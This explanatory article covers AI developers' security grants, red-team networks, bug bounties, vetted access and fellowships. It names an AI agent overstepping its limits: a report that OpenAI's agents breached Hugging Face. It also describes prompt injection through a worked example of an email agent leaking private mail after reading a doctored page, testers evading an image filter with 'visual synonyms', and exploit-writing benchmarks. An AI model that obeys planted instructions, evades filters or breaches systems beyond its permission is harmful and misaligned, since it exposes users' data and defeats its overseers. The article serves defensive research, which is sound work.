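# Grant and external red-teaming programmes for defensive AI security research

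## What these programmes are and why AI developers run them

AI developers use grant and external red-teaming programmes to pay outside researchers for defensive security work, or to give them the resources or access they need to do it. The programmes include research grants, standing lists of expert testers, rewards for reported flaws, and access to models that are not available to the general public. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, run several of the largest programmes. Most of the published figures about the programmes come from the companies themselves.

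Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, so that the system obeys the attacker. A university laboratory studying it might want to know how often a commercial AI agent (a model that can browse and act on a person's behalf) will forward private email after reading a doctored web page. To measure this rate, the laboratory must run the attack thousands of times, which costs money. It needs the current model, ideally with some safeguards switched off, so that it can tell whether the model itself or a filter around it stopped an attack. It also needs permission, because OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) prohibits even vetted users from carrying out destructive or unauthorised testing. Researchers in this position look for a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith under stated rules.

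A foundation could fund the work, but only the developer can supply all three. The laboratory could instead download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may run, and attack it without needing permission. But the results would describe that model rather than the product people use.

### Two senses of defence, and the problem of dual use

"Defensive AI security research" covers work that uses AI to protect software and networks, such as a system that finds a hole in a web server's code and writes the patch. It also covers work that protects AI systems from attack, such as a study of prompt injection. OpenAI's first call for grant proposals, in 2023, focused mostly on using AI for defence, with topics such as automatic patching, sorting incident reports and building decoy systems that trap intruders. The closest it came to protecting AI itself was a line about confidential computing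 on GPUs, the chips that run the models. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) added the resilience of AI agents against sophisticated attacks and the protection of private training data. The two kinds of work overlap in practice because a patching agent reads code written by strangers, who can plant instructions in it.

Both are dual use, meaning that a tool or finding can serve attackers as well as defenders. OpenAI illustrates the difficulty with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A maintainer might send it to patch the flaws or to begin coordinated disclosure, which means telling a product's maker about a flaw privately and publishing only after a set time or a fix. An attacker might send the same request, and the correct answer would be the same. The only evidence of ownership is the word "my", which the model cannot check. Training the model to refuse would block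 both people, and OpenAI concedes that such restrictions have created friction for good-faith work.

One solution is to judge the person instead of the request, as identity checks do. Anthropic has also tried limiting the output users receive. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer a model directly, and that the risk is much lower if the user receives only a finished patch or a security alert. This suits a hospital that wants its code repaired, but it does little for the prompt-injection laboratory, whose experiment consists of steering the model.

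Findings about AI systems are also dual use. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) warn in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that exposing a little-known jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, can speed up misuse. This is one reason the programmes often have confidentiality terms.

### Four kinds of programme

Depending on the programme, participants qualify for the benefit through a proposal, their expertise, a result or a verified identity. The laboratory could try each route.

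A research grant is money or model credits that a developer awards for a proposed project before anyone knows the results. The credits are usually API credits, which prepay for use of the developer's own models and cannot be turned into cash. OpenAI's 2023 call for proposals offered support in steps of $10,000, as API credits, direct funding or equivalents. A fellowship is similar, but it supports a person for a period of time.

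An external red team consists of people outside a developer who test its models or systems for harmful abilities and weaknesses. OpenAI includes harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure among the things such testers look for, so the term covers much more than computer security. A red-team campaign is one bounded round of testing that focuses on a particular model, system or risk. A red-team network is a standing list of approved experts from which the developer draws testers for each campaign. The call for OpenAI's network named 26 fields of interest, from chemistry to child safety, including cybersecurity. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a similar body at Microsoft, the External Red Team Alliance, which works with universities, researchers and regional experts. The developer decides what to test, and any results made public usually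 appear in a system card, the developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

A laboratory that already has a working attack could sell the result through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for each valid report of a flaw, by severity. Payment follows triage, which means checking whether a reported flaw is real, how severe it is and who must fix it. OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty in March 2026 for safety and abuse risks that do not qualify as ordinary security vulnerabilities, and Infosecurity Magazine lists prompt injection by third parties among the problems the bounty covers. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the top reward for conventional flaws in OpenAI's systems rose from $100,000 in March 2025 to nearly $172,000 in November 2026. A contest also pays for results, but from a fixed prize fund. *AI security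 company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company offered $300,000 for ways to jailbreak models from leading developers.

Finally, the laboratory could apply for vetted access, which is permission to use a more capable or less restricted model after the developer checks the user's identity and purpose. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a university applies as an organisation, while an independent researcher shows a government photo ID and can reach only the lowest of three tiers. OpenAI's offer of free access through 2027 to 100,000 academics, reported in Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), is aimed at scientific and mathematical research. It would cut the laboratory's costs but would not in itself give it vetted access.

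| Programme | What it asks for | What it gives | When it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | A written proposal | Money or API credits | Before the results |
| Red-team network | Expertise in a field the developer wants to test, and usually confidentiality | Payment for time, often early access to a model | For work in a campaign |
| Bug bounty or contest | A flaw or attack that works | Cash, up to nearly $172,000 for one flaw at OpenAI | After triage or judging |
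| Vetted access | Proof of identity and a legitimate purpose | Permission and looser safeguards, sometimes credits | No payment as such; access starts on approval |

The payment trigger also determines who bears the cost of finding nothing. If the laboratory spends six months testing an agent that resists every attack, it is paid for that useful negative result under a grant but not under a bounty.

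Developers often combine these types of programme. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a vetted-access pilot and, on the same web page, $10 million in API credits to distribute through its grant programme. The large schemes that year combined vetted access with credits so closely that an outsider can hardly assess the value of each separately.

### How the programmes grew

- February 2022: OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red-team DALL-E 2, its image generator, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. A preview for a limited number of trusted users began in April, by the account in OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022).
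- June 2023: OpenAI opened its Cybersecurity Grant Program with a fund of $1 million.
- September 2023: OpenAI called for members for its Red Teaming Network, so as to rely less on one-off selections before each big launch.
- March 2025: OpenAI widened the grant call to include the security of AI agents.
- February 2026: OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, its vetted-access pilot.
- April 2026: Anthropic gave 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, with up to $100 million in usage credits, under the scheme set out in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI extended its own pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026).
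- September and October 2026: OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support in OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). A month later Anthropic merged its two access schemes into one with three tiers, a change covered in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

OpenAI's headline commitment grew from $1 million in June 2023 to $1 billion in September 2026, but the two sums pay for different things. The $1 million was a fund for projects, and some of it could be given as cash. The $1 billion subsidises the use of OpenAI's products, with training and technical help, by water utilities, local governments, community banks and others. OpenAI aimed for it to be used within about six months. Most of it supports operational defence, and only a part, of unknown size, will fund research in the academic sense.

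The treatment of offensive work also changed. OpenAI's 2023 grant call excluded offensive-security projects. By October 2026, Anthropic had a tier in which verified organisations could develop working exploits and carry out authorised penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent. The reasoning about dual use had not changed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) relays the company's point that a capability which helps to fix a flaw can also help a criminal exploit it. Anthropic restricted who could do offensive work, whereas OpenAI's grant call had excluded the topic. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called restricting a leading model to invited users a departure from how developers had released such models until then.

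### Why developers look outside

The reason developers give most readily for these programmes is that they lack some of the expertise that testing needs. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, cite scientists who tested how well the company's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments, and say that testing also needs people who know law, medicine or the politics of a region. They also report that outside testers got past DALL-E's filter against sexual images with "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like forbidden ones, and that OpenAI strengthened the filter in response before deployment. In infrastructure security, TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* reports that OpenAI likewise hopes an outside firm, Cathedral Systems, will bring fresh perspectives to the search for weaknesses.

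Developers also cite independence as a reason to use outside testers. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside experts strengthen trust in the results by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. This argument is weaker where the developer controls the terms. OpenAI chose the testers for its Red Teaming Network, paid them for their time on projects and put the work under non-disclosure agreements, so they were not free to contradict the company in public. OpenAI did note that it had historically published many of the findings.

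Observers sometimes attribute these programmes to outside pressure, even when the developer cites openness. When OpenAI agreed in autumn 2026 to give four outside evaluators deep access to its internal systems, it argued that public reports from independent assessors would help people see how laboratories manage risk. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the decision to political pressure after OpenAI's agents had breached the AI platform Hugging Face, and treats the company's own statement as an admission. But OpenAI wrote only that the assessments also support commitments it had made under a White House accord. The timing makes ITPro's interpretation plausible but does not confirm it.

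One stated motive for the access schemes is the scale of the problem. Anthropic argues that no one organisation can solve these security problems alone, and OpenAI makes nearly the same claim. The argument is strong for software that an AI developer does not own. A model may find a flaw in a widely used library, but somebody who understands the library has to confirm the flaw and accept a fix before attackers obtain a comparable model. Both companies present early access as a way to give defenders a head start over attackers.

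For a developer's own products, scale means having more people look for flaws than the developer employs. SecurityWeek described OpenAI's higher bounties of 2025 as part of a plan to "outsource" the discovery of critical flaws, which is the reporter's word but an accurate one. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, and OpenAI did not need to employ the people who found them.

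There is little evidence that developers run these programmes to recruit staff. OpenAI's announcement of March 2025 invited grant proposals and, further down, job applications from engineers for its security programme, but it did not describe grants as a route to employment. A hiring motive is therefore an inference, though a natural one. On the same page, OpenAI is much more direct about another benefit. It works with outside experts to find gaps in its models' skills and to collect worked examples of security reasoning for training.

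Reputation is partly a stated motive, since Ahmad and colleagues list public trust and the legitimacy of risk assessments among the benefits of red-teaming. Observers also consider commerce and timing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* noted that the $1 billion consisted of credits, access and training rather than cash, and that OpenAI announced it on the day it released a model it rated Critical, the top level on its own scale of cyber risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* also described it as credit against the company's own products. Rivalry may play a part, as WAM's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity initiative* (2026) placed the launch of Daybreak in May, shortly after Anthropic's coalition. Support can also promote sales, as when OpenAI offered verified government bodies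 one tier of Daybreak at half the commercial price.

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study based on 26 interviews and observation at three public red-teaming events, asks whose interests the testing protects, and whether developers are securing the public or using it as a resource. The question has some force here, though the help may still be valuable to those who receive it. For credits, part of the answer depends on additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened without the programme. A water utility that could never have afforded the tools and now repairs its systems with them gains far more than a bank that gets a discount on a subscription it was about to buy anyway.

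## How a research grant is applied for and awarded

OpenAI's public documents on its Cybersecurity Grant Program cover most of the process from call to award. They include the call for proposals, an application form, legal terms and two progress reports. OpenAI explains in detail what applicants must write, but says very little about how it chooses among proposals.

### The call for proposals

When OpenAI opened the programme in June 2023, it gave three aims: to get the most capable AI to defenders first, to develop ways to measure how good models are at security work, and to improve discussion between the AI and security fields. It suggested 16 kinds of project. Some would help specialists with tasks such as the forensic examination of a device. Others would help ordinary programmers, for example by moving old code into memory-safe languages, which rule out a common class of security flaw.

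OpenAI had $1 million to award in increments of $10,000, so it could support at most 100 projects, and fewer if any needed more than the minimum. It set no deadline and judged proposals as they arrived. This suits a team that comes across a problem mid-year, but the team cannot tell how much of the fund is left.

OpenAI strongly preferred practical tools, methods and processes to theory, and gave priority to applicants with a clear plan for sharing their results. A company that wanted to keep its tool private would therefore have had a weak application. OpenAI excluded offensive-security projects without defining them, but a project's purpose probably mattered more than its method. The exclusion cannot have covered all work that imitates an attacker, because OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) lists among the funded projects an MIT group that was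 automating parts of red-teaming.

### Filling in the form

OpenAI advises applicants in its *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* that a small, well-executed project tends to have more impact than a large one spread thin. It also invites them to send data on cases where current models fail at security tasks. OpenAI does not explain how reviewers use each answer, so their likely reasoning, as described below, is inferred from the questions.

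Suppose the prompt-injection laboratory from the previous section applies for a grant. Its two researchers want to measure how often their email attack succeeds and whether any of three defences lowers the success rate. The details of their proposal are invented.

**Applicant information.** OpenAI asks applicants from a company or university to use their organisation's email address. A reviewer can then connect the proposal to an institution and look up the team's earlier work. People can also use this part of the form to offer existing datasets to OpenAI or propose collaborations that do not fit a grant. OpenAI warns them not to send confidential or personal data.

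In the one-sentence summary, the laboratory writes: "We will measure how often an email agent leaks private messages after reading a doctored web page, compare three defences, and release the test." A reviewer can see from this whether the topic fits the programme and whether the project is defensive. The last two clauses matter because a project that only produced leaks would look offensive.

The **problem statement** can be up to 200 words long. In it, the laboratory explains that an email agent reads pages written by strangers while it has access to its owner's messages, and reports that 12 of 200 doctored pages (6%) caused a leak in a pilot. The limit leaves little room for general remarks about why AI security matters. A reviewer can judge whether the problem exists and whether the team has evidence of it before reading about the proposed solution.

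The **full proposal** can be up to 3,000 words. OpenAI wants all of it in plain text, without links or images, and accepts a link to a PDF only for information that the text does not contain. The laboratory therefore has to explain in words that it will write 500 doctored pages and show each one to the agent ten times with no defence and ten times with each of the three defences, for a total of 20,000 runs.

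This level of detail lets a reviewer check whether the experiment would answer the question. If the laboratory had planned ten pages with 500 repeats each, it would have learned a lot about those ten pages but little about any others. Even with 500 pages, if each page either always worked or never did, the repeats would add no information, and a measured rate of 6% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The laboratory could then detect a defence that cut the rate to 1%, but not one that cut it to 5%.

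OpenAI also lists some basics for the proposal to cover. Applicants should explain who is involved, what they will do, when and where they will do it, and why it matters. They should also address the following points:

- *New datasets.* The laboratory will create the 500 pages and a log of every run. Other researchers could reuse both, which makes the grant more valuable, but a collection of working attacks is also useful to criminals. The laboratory therefore proposes to hold back any page that still works until the agent's developer has had time to respond.
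- *Models.* The laboratory names the agent it wants to test and asks for a version without the outer safety filter. OpenAI does not promise such access in the grant terms, so the laboratory also says what it could learn with the filter on. A reviewer can judge whether ordinary credits are enough.
- *Sharing.* The laboratory will publish its code under an open licence and its findings in a free report. OpenAI has said that it prioritises applications with a clear plan of this kind, so a vague answer here is costly.

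Applicants link to research papers and briefly explain why each is relevant. Reviewers can then see whether the team knows the earlier work and whether somebody has already answered the team's research question. The instructions do not restrict the list to the applicant's own papers, so a newcomer can still complete it.

OpenAI asks applicants to list one milestone per line, each with a month and year. The laboratory plans to finish the pages in January, the runs in March and the public release in June. A reviewer can consider whether two people could do this in the time, and OpenAI could later check progress against the dates.

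Applicants say whether they want a full research grant or only API credits, and justify the request. OpenAI also asks what they could achieve with different amounts. At an assumed 50 cents a run, the laboratory's 20,000 runs would cost $10,000, which equals one increment of the original fund.

| Amount | Form of support | What the laboratory would do |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Credits | Make 20,000 runs on one model |
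| $20,000 | Credits | Repeat the experiment on a second model |
| $50,000 | $20,000 in credits and $30,000 in cash | Also pay a part-time programmer to turn the test into a tool that other developers can run |

A budget with several levels lets OpenAI make a smaller award instead of rejecting the proposal, and it shows what the team lacks. The first two levels pay only for computing, which costs OpenAI less than the face value of the credits if it has capacity to spare. The third pays for a person, which credits cannot do.

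Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023), only authorised people at the company may read submissions, but applicants should still not send anything confidential or sensitive. A laboratory should therefore leave its best unpublished attack out of the proposal. Applicants must also disclose related research and any outside funding for it, which helps reviewers judge whether the project would go ahead without the grant.

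### What OpenAI discloses about selection

OpenAI has sole discretion over which proposals it funds. It reads proposals as they come in and contacts teams that show promise, even if it cannot fund them immediately. It does not promise everyone a reply, because thousands of people applied in earlier rounds. A team that improves its idea may submit the full proposal again and mark it as a revision.

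These rules are hard to use together. If the laboratory hears nothing for three months, OpenAI may have rejected the proposal, kept it for later or not yet reviewed it. The laboratory can revise the proposal, but it has to guess what was wrong. It might cut the budget when the reviewer thought the proposal was too short.

OpenAI has not published the names or number of the reviewers, their scoring method, the weight they give to each part of the form, or any reasons for rejection. The public documents also do not cover how it handles conflicts of interest, such as a proposal to study a weakness that would embarrass the company.

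OpenAI has been more open about a grant in another field. *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) lists ten review criteria, including scientific rigour, feasibility and the ability to produce trustworthy findings whether or not they favour AI companies. It also announces a panel of internal experts and advisers, a closing date, a notification date for successful applicants and a maximum award of $1 million. Grant holders must send an interim update and a final report.

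The security programme could do much the same. One reason to keep the reviewers' names private is that an attacker might target people who read about unfixed flaws. But OpenAI tells applicants not to send sensitive details, and this concern does not apply to the criteria. Publishing the criteria would let rejected applicants assess their own proposals and let outsiders check the awards against a stated standard. It would not ensure that rejected applicants hear back, since even in the teen programme OpenAI gives no status updates on applications it does not select.

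### How many applicants succeed

OpenAI has given three counts of applications, but only one of them comes with a total for funded projects.

| Date | Applications | Funded projects |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Over 600 received | Eight named as examples, no total |
| March 2025 | Over 1,000 reviewed | 28 |
| Application page, undated | "Thousands" in earlier rounds | No figure |

According to the figures OpenAI released in March 2025, it had reviewed more than 1,000 applications and funded 28, a rate below 2.8%. The figures for June 2024 do not give a second rate, because OpenAI described the eight projects as only "a few" of those it had supported.

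The application page mentions "thousands" of applications, so the rate may have fallen further. With 2,000 applications for the same 28 awards, it would be 1.4%. However, the page is undated, and its count probably includes applications that arrived after March 2025. OpenAI may also have funded more projects since then.

The 2.8% award rate per application shows that the programme was very selective, but it is not the same as a team's chance of success. OpenAI accepts revised proposals, and each one may count as a new application. If every team had applied twice, 1,000 applications would represent 500 teams, and 28 awards to different teams would mean that 5.6% of teams succeeded. OpenAI has not said how many applications were revisions, or how many it could reject immediately because they were incomplete or proposed offensive work, so a well-prepared laboratory cannot work out its own odds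 from the 2.8% rate.

The average award is unknown because OpenAI announced the size of the $1 million fund in 2023 but has not said how much of it the 28 projects received. If it followed its rule of $10,000 steps, they received at least $280,000, an average of $10,000. If it also stayed within the original fund, they received at most $1 million, an average of about $35,700. OpenAI has confirmed neither condition. It may have added money after 2023, and it may have given some teams support with no cash value attached.

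Even a correct average could hide large differences between grants. For example, 27 projects could have received $10,000 each and one $730,000 from the same $1 million. Credits also make the average harder to interpret, because a dollar of credit at OpenAI's list price is worth less to most researchers than a dollar in cash.

Grant directories do not establish the size of actual awards. Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program* gives a range of $10,000 to $1 million, but these figures match the smallest funding step and the entire original fund, and are not evidence of what was awarded. The directory also reports a median grant of $215,000 from the 2024 tax filing of OpenAI's non-profit body. At that size, 28 awards would have cost about $6 million, six times the announced fund. The largest grants in the filing went to research on controlling very advanced AI and to an AI safety fund.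 The filing may not cover the security programme, since the application form names a different legal entity, OpenAI OpCo, LLC.

### From promising ideas to proven records

OpenAI has changed the programme twice. In March 2025 OpenAI named five priority areas:

- finding and patching software flaws with AI
- preventing models from exposing private training data
- detecting and responding to advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled attackers who stay inside a network for a long time
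- making AI work more accurately and reliably with existing security tools
- making AI agents more resistant to attack.

The last area fits the prompt-injection laboratory exactly. In 2023 the laboratory would have had to argue that its topic belonged in the programme. That argument could succeed, since OpenAI had funded a Berkeley laboratory's work on prompt injection by 2024.

OpenAI also introduced microgrants, which are API credits for testing an idea quickly, but did not say how large they were. Credits had been available since 2023. The main change was that a team no longer had to present a quick prototype as a full research project. The laboratory might use a microgrant for its pilot of 200 pages, then apply for the larger experiment once it has the results.

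The second change was much bigger. In February 2026 OpenAI offered $10 million in API credits, ten times the original fund, and wanted them to go to teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. An update from the same date, reproduced by Grantable, describes the programme's new focus as "large-scale deployment of our models to accelerate cyber defense". This purpose differs from research, since a project can deploy a model on a large scale without testing any new idea, and a valuable experiment may need only a few thousand runs.

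Two months later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) confirmed the first four recipients. Socket and Semgrep work on the security of the software supply chain, the outside packages programmers use to build their products. Calif and Trail of Bits combine AI models with human experts to find flaws. Semgrep (2026) also calls itself one of four initial recipients. Neither OpenAI nor Semgrep gave the size of an award, and it can't be calculated by dividing $10 million by four, because OpenAI was still inviting other teams to apply.

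All four are security companies. Of the eight projects OpenAI highlighted in 2024, five came from university laboratories, two from companies and one from an individual. Neither list is complete, and OpenAI may have picked the 2024 examples for variety, but the difference is what one would expect from the new criterion.

Funders have good reasons to prefer teams with a track record. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer needs 12 minutes to read a full-length proposal of 3,000 words, so a thousand proposals take 200 hours, or five working weeks, before anybody discusses them. A list of flaws that a team has already fixed is quicker to check. A public record also helps address concerns about misuse. *Socket Selected for OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Socket received, along with its credits, access to models that refuse fewer security requests, through OpenAI's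 vetted-access scheme. A public record gives OpenAI some assurance about who will use these models.

A team's experience also protects the people who receive its results. An AI model can produce many false reports of flaws, which the volunteers who maintain open-source software have to sort through. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a later project to help those maintainers, engineers from Trail of Bits checked every finding by hand before passing it on. An inexperienced team with the same credits could have given the maintainers more work.

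The criterion disadvantages people whose work does not produce that sort of record. A doctoral student with a new method may never have repaired a flaw in a widely used program. The prompt-injection laboratory might have years of relevant publications and still do badly, because it studies how AI agents behave and does not patch open-source code. The criterion therefore favours using AI for defence over protecting AI itself, even though agent security remained one of the priorities from 2025. Credits without cash are also an obstacle for a university that needs to pay a researcher.

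It is also harder to show that supporting an experienced company leads to work that would not have happened otherwise. According to Gooding, Socket already used OpenAI's models to examine new software packages for malicious code, and had invested in this approach before the programmes existed. Socket's website also advertises a $60 million investment round that valued the company at $1 billion. The credits may well have let Socket examine more packages or use better models, which would benefit the public, but some may have replaced money it would have spent anyway. The laboratory, by contrast, might not be able to run its experiment without the $10,000.

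Early recipients can also gain an advantage in later applications. Trail of Bits and Calif received credits in April 2026, and by June both were working with OpenAI on Patch the Planet. This is reasonable if they did good work, but it gives them a longer record for the next application. A programme that wanted both quick repairs and new ideas could reserve part of its budget for applicants without a record, perhaps through microgrants like those of 2025. OpenAI has not said whether any of the $10 million is for microgrants.

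### Where the programme stands

The programme still appears to be open. OpenAI's application page invites focused research ideas, and Grantable lists the programme as accepting proposals all year. *Open AI*, a notice from the research office at Technion, an Israeli university, gives the date 31 December 2026. This may be a placeholder, since OpenAI gives no deadline in its call, form or terms.

On the application form, OpenAI recommends a small project and offers a choice between a full research grant and credits. In its newer announcements, from 2026, it offers credits to established teams for large-scale work. OpenAI has not explained whether the original fund still has money, or whether it judges both kinds of applicant by the same standard. Its last count of funded projects is from March 2025, before the larger round.

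OpenAI has made its largest commitments outside the grant programme, which it did not mention when it announced $1 billion of support for defenders in September 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Unveils $25 Million AWS Credit Initiative* reports a further offer of credits for Amazon's cloud service, also to protect essential services. These schemes help some of the people excluded by a rule that requires a proven record. According to Help Net Security, the $1 billion is for teams without the budgets, tools or expertise of large enterprises. A small water utility, for example, can seek help without a record of repairing other people's software.

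The application is much shorter too. In *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, OpenAI asks what an organisation protects and how credits would help it find, prioritise and fix flaws, but does not ask for a hypothesis, a method or a plan to publish. Selection is no clearer than in the grant programme, however. The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* points out that OpenAI has not published detailed criteria for assessing independent open-source projects. The prompt-injection laboratory could try this form if its university counts as a non-profit organisation, but it would have to describe its experiment as a way of protecting the university's own systems. The older grant form suits its proposal better, if OpenAI still funds such research.

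## Research credits, fellowships and pooled funds at other developers

A team without one of OpenAI's security grants can still get support before it has results. OpenAI and Anthropic give many researchers small amounts of model credit, and pay far fewer people to do research full-time under a mentor. Four developers have also put money into a joint fund. The awards range from $1,000 in credits to $600,000 in cash.

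### Small awards of model credits

Anthropic offers credits to researchers working on AI safety and alignment topics it considers a high priority. Alignment research is work on making a model's aims match what people intend. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), the usual award is $1,000 in API credits, with more in rare cases. Applicants describe their team and topic on an online form, and Anthropic evaluates the forms on the first Monday of each month. It receives thousands of applications a month and replies only to the successful ones. An applicant who hears nothing soon after the first Monday can therefore conclude that the application failed, unlike applicants to OpenAI's grant programme, who can't tell from silence.

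Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* dates the first research access to 2022, before the company sold Claude commercially. Under Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes*, researchers used to apply by emailing two or three sentences about their plan and links to earlier work, and could expect a reply within a few business days. Anthropic revised the programme substantially in July 2024.

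OpenAI's Researcher Access Program awards at most $1,000 in credits. According to the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, it is open only to people with an active affiliation to a university or other research organisation, and to nonprofits that do research. OpenAI particularly wants to help researchers with little money or institutional support. It reviews applications in March, June, September and December, checking whether the topic fits and whether the applicant and institution are genuine. It then emails applicants. The credits arrive four to six weeks later and expire after a year. They stay with the institution named in the application, so a researcher who moves to another university has to apply again.

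Neither programme is mainly for security work. OpenAI's topics include the misuse of its models and ways to red-team them. On its application portal, OpenAI also asks whether models can stay safe under adversarial inputs, which would cover prompt injection. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* omits that question and adds topics such as economics and interface design. Neither list clearly covers projects that use AI to patch software.

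For the prompt-injection laboratory, $1,000 would pay for one pass through the 500 doctored pages under all four conditions, at the assumed 50 cents a run. The full plan has ten passes and would cost $10,000. The margin of error would be about two percentage points with one pass and about 0.7 points at best with ten. A small award can therefore buy a reasonably good first answer, provided that somebody else pays the people who write the pages.

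The restrictions on using the credits are a bigger obstacle than the amount. Both companies limit the credits to publicly available models and hold researchers to the ordinary usage rules. Anthropic acts against an account when its rate of violations passes a threshold, and it makes no exception here for red-teaming or jailbreaking research. So a laboratory that sends only attacks may look worse than a large customer that sends the same number among millions of harmless requests. OpenAI lets researchers appeal suspensions they think are mistaken, but they may lose weeks of work in the meantime.

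Anthropic has two ways around this. It sends people who study jailbreaks to its bug bounty. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption for their account. The second route makes sense for the company because an employee can vouch for the work, but it favours researchers with contacts there.

OpenAI's free access for 100,000 academics is much larger and serves a different purpose. Axios reports that each person selected can invite four collaborators from the same institution, so the offer could reach half a million people. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes it as model access, training and hands-on support for scientific work, and distinguishes it from the Researcher Access Program and its API credits. It is better suited to scientists who use a model as a tool than to laboratories that need to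 run thousands of automated attacks on one.

### Support for security benchmarks

Anthropic's credit programme, the External Researcher Access Program, is open to at least one kind of security research. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and was supporting further benchmarks through the programme. ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure how well a model can write an exploit, a working attack built on a known flaw.

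*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, which Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built from 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch, and has to write an attack. Software, rather than a person or an AI model, then checks the attack for 16 separate capabilities, the highest of which is running any code the attacker chooses.

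*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader. It tests whether AI agents can turn a vulnerability into a concrete effect such as unauthorised access to files. Its 898 tasks come from V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. An agent normally has two hours to break into a target and retrieve a secret string, and a separate model judges whether the agent used the intended flaw.

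Anthropic has not said how much its support was worth or how much of it was money, credits or staff time. It certainly included staff time, because Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, two of the five people who wrote Anthropic's article, are also among ExploitGym's 16 authors. Anthropic also ran the tests of its own models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which the ordinary credit programme would not have covered because the model was unreleased. For ExploitBench, Anthropic gave the results and full transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them.

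This arrangement gave the academics results from a model they could not have tested with ordinary credits. It also meant that a developer helped build tests on which its models would later compete. Automatic scoring, outside verification and, in ExploitGym, the involvement of security researchers from OpenAI and Google reduce that concern. A university group without such contacts can apply through the credit programme, but may not get the same help.

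### Fellowships

Anthropic initially planned for its Fellows Program to take 10 to 15 people for six months. Placements now last four months, and Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025.

The programme has a separate security track. In its advertisement for fellows starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic sought people to speed up the defensive use of AI to secure code and infrastructure. It offered:

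- a stipend of $3,850 a week for 40 hours' work, with equivalents in pounds and Canadian dollars
- about $15,000 a month for computing, plus other research expenses
- mentoring by Anthropic researchers, with five potential security mentors named
- a shared workspace in Berkeley or London, or remote work within the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

The stipend is about $65,000 over 17 weeks, and four months of computing costs $60,000. Excluding mentors' time, a fellow costs Anthropic about $125,000, which is 125 times the usual award of credits. Anthropic gives the same stipend in another advertisement for fellowships in several fields. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) still lists the security track for the cohort starting in January 2027.

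Applicants need to program fluently in Python, but they do not need a doctorate or published papers. Experience with penetration testing or a record of reporting security flaws helps in the security track. Constellation, a nonprofit that supports AI safety research, manages the applications and interviews. Candidates go through a reference check, technical assessments and a research discussion. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, so applicants must already have the right to work in one of the three countries, which excludes most of the world's security researchers.

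Fellows have less freedom to choose their topic than grant holders. Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with the mentor. One of the laboratory's two researchers could apply and hope to find a mentor interested in prompt injection, which fits both the security track and the programme's work on adversarial robustness. The researcher would have to leave the laboratory's own project for four months. Fellows also work mostly with open-source models and public APIs, so the researcher might not get access to the unfiltered agent that the laboratory wants.

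Anthropic expects fellows to aim for a public output, such as a paper. In the security advertisement it reported that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers, and in autumn 2026 it reported that over 65% had published work from the fellowship. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that the programme got worse, because some papers may be written but not yet published, and a fast-growing programme has many recent fellows who have not had time to publish.

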